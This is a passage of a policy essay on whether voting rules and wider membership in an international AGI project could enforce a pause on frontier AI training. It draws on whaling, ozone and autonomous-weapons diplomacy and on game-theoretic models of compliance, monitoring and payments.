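This commission has already lost a limit because it expired. The limit spread the catch of krill, small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat, across several parts of the ocean. It lapsed in 2024 when members could not agree to renew it, so no government had to persuade the others to lift it. In the next season boats could concentrate on the richest grounds, and they reached the overall catch limit early. An AGI project that needed unanimity to renew a safety limit could lose it in the same way.

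### The same states under two voting rules

In most comparisons over time, technology and politics change along with the membership, which makes the effect of membership hard to isolate. Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, allow a different comparison because largely the same governments have considered the issue in the same years under two decision rules.

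The UN General Assembly has 193 members and decides by majority. In 2023, 152 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons. In 2024, the vote was 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly created a new forum to discuss the subject (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024). In December 2025, the vote was 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions (UN, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The 2026 resolution had 163 supporters (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

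The other body is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. An expert group reached consensus on a text in September 2026. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, many governments wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and other military powers blocked this, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The parties instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "international instrument" and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

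Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC 2026). Both assessments are reasonable, because governments will now draft a text after more than ten years of talks, but any one party can still stop it from becoming a treaty obligation under the convention.

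JURIST cites Stop Killer Robots' count of 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up 77% of its membership. That would have been enough to open negotiations without the United States or Russia under a two-thirds rule, or even under the IWC's three-quarters rule.

Development-first states were not the main obstacle. Brazil was one of the seven countries that led the push for a binding text. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States cast the only six votes against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution. Saudi Arabia and China abstained. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates either voted for it or did not vote.

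This fits Tsebelis's absorption rule. Even without dozens of the smaller states, the Geneva conference would not have produced a treaty mandate, because the United States and Russia would still have refused. The case also supports the suspicion that the first obstacle to a pause would be the leading AI power rather than states that might join later.

The large majorities at the General Assembly in New York are weaker evidence that those states would vote for a pause that required them to give something up. The 2025 resolution called on the convention's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Easier voting in the Assembly produced broader support for this text, but General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and a government could vote for this one without giving up any weapons.

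Majority voting alone would not ensure that a joint AGI project with many members could block unsafe steps. If a majority could order a halt, some governments that support non-binding UN General Assembly resolutions might vote differently, and the leading state might refuse to take part.

### Why a training run is a harder case

These five cases are well-known disputes rather than a random sample of organisations that grew, so they can reveal ways in which membership affects restraint but not how often each occurs. People remember the IWC because its new members reversed its purpose. An organisation that admitted forty states and carried on as before would attract much less attention.

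The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of new members. The ozone treaty had a fund, good substitutes and alarming science, while the Seabed Authority has no fund, no good substitutes and much less public attention. Even with each other's voting rules, the Seabed Authority might still struggle to agree on limits, and the ozone treaty might still have succeeded.

All five bodies have worked slowly. Governments adopted the whaling ban ten years after it was first proposed, and it took effect three or more years later. Industrial countries ended most CFC use eight years after they signed the Montreal Protocol. An AI company can train many generations of models in that time. Recruiting enough states to win a vote would be too slow to help in an emergency, but it could matter a great deal for standing limits that the project had years to negotiate.

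Outsiders can also observe most of these activities more easily than AI research. A whaling fleet needs ships and ports, and a seabed mine needs a large vessel in a known place. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen unexpectedly, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

Yet governments cheated even where inspection looked easy. Soviet whaling fleets hid about 180,000 kills from the IWC in the decades after the Second World War. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but inspectors would find it harder to tell whether its chips were running a hospital's software or continuing a training run the members had voted to stop.

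## Whether a vote to slow down would bind the states that lost it

Japan left the International Whaling Commission after losing a 2018 vote on whaling. A government that lost a vote on pausing AGI could also leave, or it could stay in the project and let its laboratories carry on. No outside authority could force the United States or China to stop a training run, yet people who fear how new members would vote and people who welcome their votes both tend to assume that the losing side would obey.

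### When an outvoted government obeys

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model governments that vote repeatedly on whether to act together. Each action works only if every member takes part, and it gives each member a benefit, B. Taking part costs some governments less than B and others more, and a government learns its own cost only when the decision comes up.

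A high-cost government that loses the vote can defy it and save the difference between its cost and B. In the model, cooperation then ends for good. The government therefore obeys only if

cost − B ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U

U is what an average decision is worth to a member under the voting rule. The discount factor, δ, is how much a government values the next decision compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, all future decisions together are worth nine times U, but if δ is 0.5, they are worth only U.

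Suppose three governments host frontier laboratories, and a pause works only if all three stop. A pause brings each government a benefit of 10 and a loss of either 4 or 14, with equal probability, so a willing government gains 6 overall and an unwilling one loses 4. Under simple majority, a pause passes if at least two governments are willing. All three are willing one time in eight, and each then gains 6. Exactly two are willing three times in eight, and the average gain is then (6 + 6 − 4)/3, or about 2.7. The expected gain per vote, U, is therefore 1.75, and the outvoted government obeys only if δ is at least 0.70.

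If δ is lower, majority rule fails, and the best workable rule is unanimity, which never requires a government to act against its own interest. But under unanimity the three governments would pause one time in eight instead of one time in two, and the average decision would be worth 0.75 instead of 1.75.

Requiring a supermajority doesn't solve the problem, because in a bigger group, a government that loses under a three-quarters rule gains just as much by defying the decision as one that loses under a simple majority.

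### How new members change the incentive to obey

The table extends the example to larger groups that all decide by simple majority. The governments that host laboratories are still equally likely to be willing or unwilling.

| Members | Value of an average decision to a host | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three hosts | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| Nine hosts, with a pause still worth 10 to each | 1.18 | 0.77 |
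| Nine hosts, with a pause worth 12 to each | 2.18 | 0.48 |
| Three hosts, plus six states without laboratories that always vote to pause | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In the second row, each host gets its way less often because its vote decides fewer results, so it has less reason to stay loyal. In the third row, the six new hosts would otherwise have trained dangerous models themselves, so a pause that includes them is worth more to everyone, and this added benefit outweighs the loss of influence.

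The last row shows a problem with admitting many cautious states. The six newcomers can order a pause and lose nothing by it, while the hosts must stop even when none of them wants to. The cautious side wins every vote, but the hosts become more willing to ignore the result.

Maggi and Morelli also find that majority rule is easier to sustain when members usually want the same thing. They predict that growing organisations move from unanimity to majority rule and never move back, but they assume that newcomers are just like existing members. That assumption is a poor fit for a project that expands to include Gulf investors and African governments.

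### Why a pause is especially hard to enforce

The discount factor reflects both a government's patience and the chance that cooperation will still matter at the next decision. Suppose a government values the next decision at 95% of this one, but sees a 30% chance that someone will build AGI before then and no longer need partners. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, which is too low for majority rule to work among the three hosts.

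The stakes also vary between decisions. With a discount factor of 0.8, the three hosts would obey an ordinary pause that gave the loser a net loss of 4, but would defy a rare one that gave it a net loss of 20. For organisations that face both kinds of decision, Maggi and Morelli find that the best workable arrangement can be majority rule for technical matters and unanimity for sensitive ones. An AGI project might therefore be able to set its test standards by majority vote but struggle to impose a long pause that way.

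If a halt is the default, the states that want to continue must win the vote, but the halt still depends on the host keeping the chips idle.

A government could also defy a pause secretly. In Gan's two-country example, a 32% chance of catching a secret run in time is enough to deter one at the start of a pause. Monitoring has to become more intensive as computing power grows, and after 18.9 months it costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates depend on invented national payoffs, but they suggest that a long pause approved by vote could become unworkable even if no government changed its position.

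Gan also finds that it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter a rival that matches the leader's computing power as to deter a weaker one. A newcomer with large data centres would therefore need much more monitoring, though it might also be more dangerous if left unmonitored.

### Who would have to stop

A pause in frontier AI development currently depends mainly on the governments of the United States and China. Poleg, using a database of notable AI models, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold or made since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

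The states that make chips and chip-making machines can stop deliveries, but installed chips would keep working. An embargo would therefore do little to enforce a three-month pause, though it could do much more to enforce a limit lasting several years.

Governments already use this power without a vote. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. That is about 6% of the world's AI computing capacity as counted in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

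If Kenya voted for a pause, its vote could help the motion pass and make it more embarrassing for other states to defy the result, but Kenya would have no frontier training run to stop and no chip exports to withhold. Some states without AI laboratories have other leverage. Forethought suggests that governments bargaining with the United States could threaten to close their markets to American AI products or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. India could make such threats more credibly than Rwanda because it has a large market and many engineers.

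A newcomer with large data centres is different because it can switch them off. Europe 2031 forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold around 11% of the world's AI computing by the end of the decade. If the United Arab Emirates hosted part of a frontier training run, its government could cut the power even if it had voted to pause and lost.

I think hosting a data centre gives a state more power to stop a training run than to continue one. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI, so the chips in a Gulf data centre may well belong to one of them. A host that wanted to defy a pause might need that company's staff and software, and eventually replacement chips that the US government could withhold.

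Newcomers would still not physically control any of the project's computing under Forethought's plan, which puts half of it in the United States and the rest in other founding states. They could help pass a stricter safety policy, but only founders would have to stop the project's own run.

This gap between votes and control may be a reason to give fewer states a vote. In *Optimal voting rules for international organizations*, Caro-Burnett extends Maggi and Morelli's approach to unequal members and finds that the best self-enforcing rule often gives votes to only some of them. Maggi and Morelli suspect that powerful members would need vetoes, because those members lose less if the organisation breaks up.

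### Leaving, and refusal by the United States

Forethought's draft treaty does not say how a member could leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state generally can't withdraw from such a treaty unless all the parties agree, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. A state could also try to leave by arguing that circumstances had changed fundamentally. Finke finds it hard to predict when that argument would succeed, but thinks one likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

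Whether a state is legally bound may have little effect on what it does. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built nuclear weapons, although many members do not recognise the withdrawal.

Finke recommends letting a state leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That is longer than a three-month pause, so a government that gave notice on the day it lost the vote could not avoid the pause without breaking the treaty. A permanent computing limit is easier to escape, because a state can give notice and leave four months later.

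MIRI's proposal would make leaving much harder. A departing state would have to help neutralise its own large clusters of AI chips over 12 months, and the remaining states could sabotage or destroy any later attempt it made to build superintelligence. The United States and China together might impose this on a smaller state, but it is hard to see who would impose it on the United States.

If Washington refused to pause, its partners in an Intelsat for AGI would have to rely on the kill switches, assuming Washington had accepted them and not disabled them. Chips that enforce agreed rules automatically would offer a similar safeguard, but Aarne and Petrie point out that a state that secretly bypassed the restrictions could gain a long lead while its rivals worked out how to unlock their own chips. If an agreement relied only on inspections, those rivals could resume training as soon as they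 discovered the cheating.

A pause would be much more secure if the leading states wanted it for their own sake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests, and is more likely to do so the more harm governments expect from losing control of AI. The American president has rejected global control, but his government's view of that harm could still change. In September, fears of catastrophic AI risk topped the agenda for a coming meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two leaders could stop without the votes of India or Brazil if both wanted to, and those votes probably wouldn't stop them if neither did.

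### Paying governments to accept restraint

Payments can make a reluctant government willing to obey. Suppose the two willing hosts in the first example each promise to pay 1.5 to the outvoted one, which reduces its loss from 4 to 1. It would then obey if its discount factor were at least 0.36. But the payers would keep their promise only if their own discount factor were at least 0.46. Majority rule therefore works with a discount factor of at least 0.46, instead of the 0.70 needed without payments.

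Maggi and Morelli point out that paying a government in advance does not help secure compliance, because once it has the money, it gains just as much by defying the decision as it would have without the payment.

Payments can also give willing governments a reason to pretend to be unwilling. In the group of three, a willing government that voted against a pause in order to collect the payment of 3 would lose about 1.5 on average, because its vote would often defeat a pause it wanted. In a group of nine with the same payment, it would gain about 0.5, because the pause would more often pass anyway. Wider membership could therefore make consent more expensive even if no government became less cautious.

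Under Forethought's proposal, countries "in good standing" get the main benefits whether or not they join. These countries must verifiably not have tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission, and must not have attacked members. In return they get free equity, paid access to models that the project has opened to them, trade in AI-made products, promises to respect their sovereignty, and a fair share of newly valuable resources. Countries that lose good standing lose all AI-related trade.

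Giving states outside the project benefits in return for staying under the training limit would restrain them without adding vetoes inside the project. This would matter most for states such as India or the Emirates, which may soon be able to train above the limit. Rwanda would receive benefits for giving up something it could not do anyway. There may still be good reasons to offer it those benefits, including fairness and discouraging it from hosting someone else's forbidden run.

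How well a payment works depends on whether the project can withdraw it and whether it keeps its value during a pause.

| Payment | Can the project withdraw it? | Effect of a pause on its value |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an approved model | Yes, immediately | None |
| Equity | Future profits only, if the rules allow it | Delays profits from the next model |
| Advanced chips | Future deliveries only | None |
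| Early access to the next model | Yes | Delays the benefit |
| Aid paid each year | Yes, from the next payment | None |

Chips are a risky reward because they also give the recipient more capacity to train AI models. Forethought would let only members buy frontier chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a stricter exchange, in which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. That gives governments a reason to keep their rules, since they will need new chips, but it doesn't make them vote for any particular pause.

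### When promised access creates pressure to release

Benefits that depend on new models can lead the countries receiving them to oppose slowing down. If the project were worth $1 trillion and returned 10% a year, the 10% of equity given free to countries in good standing would earn them a total of $10 billion a year. Most of these countries would have no vote on whether to release a model, but they would have a reason to lobby for its release. Those that later bought voting shares would have a stronger reason.

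Forethought's draft treaty guarantees access only to models the project has chosen to open, so withholding an unsafe model would not break the treaty. But it might still seem like a broken bargain, because India would have given up training its own frontier models, and that sacrifice would grow as the project's best private model pulled further ahead of the one Indians could use. India could then demand a release and threaten to start a forbidden run if the project refused. Rwanda could also demand a release, but it could not make that threat. So the states whose restraint is most worth securing could also put the most pressure on the project to deploy.

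The project could reduce that pressure by compensating states with benefits that do not depend on the next release, much as the ozone treaty's fund paid for new equipment. A pause could free up resources for some of these benefits. In Gan's model, a laboratory working at full speed uses half its computing power for research on stronger models. If the project stopped that research, it could divide the spare computing power between safety work and cheaper use of approved models in countries that had agreed to wait.
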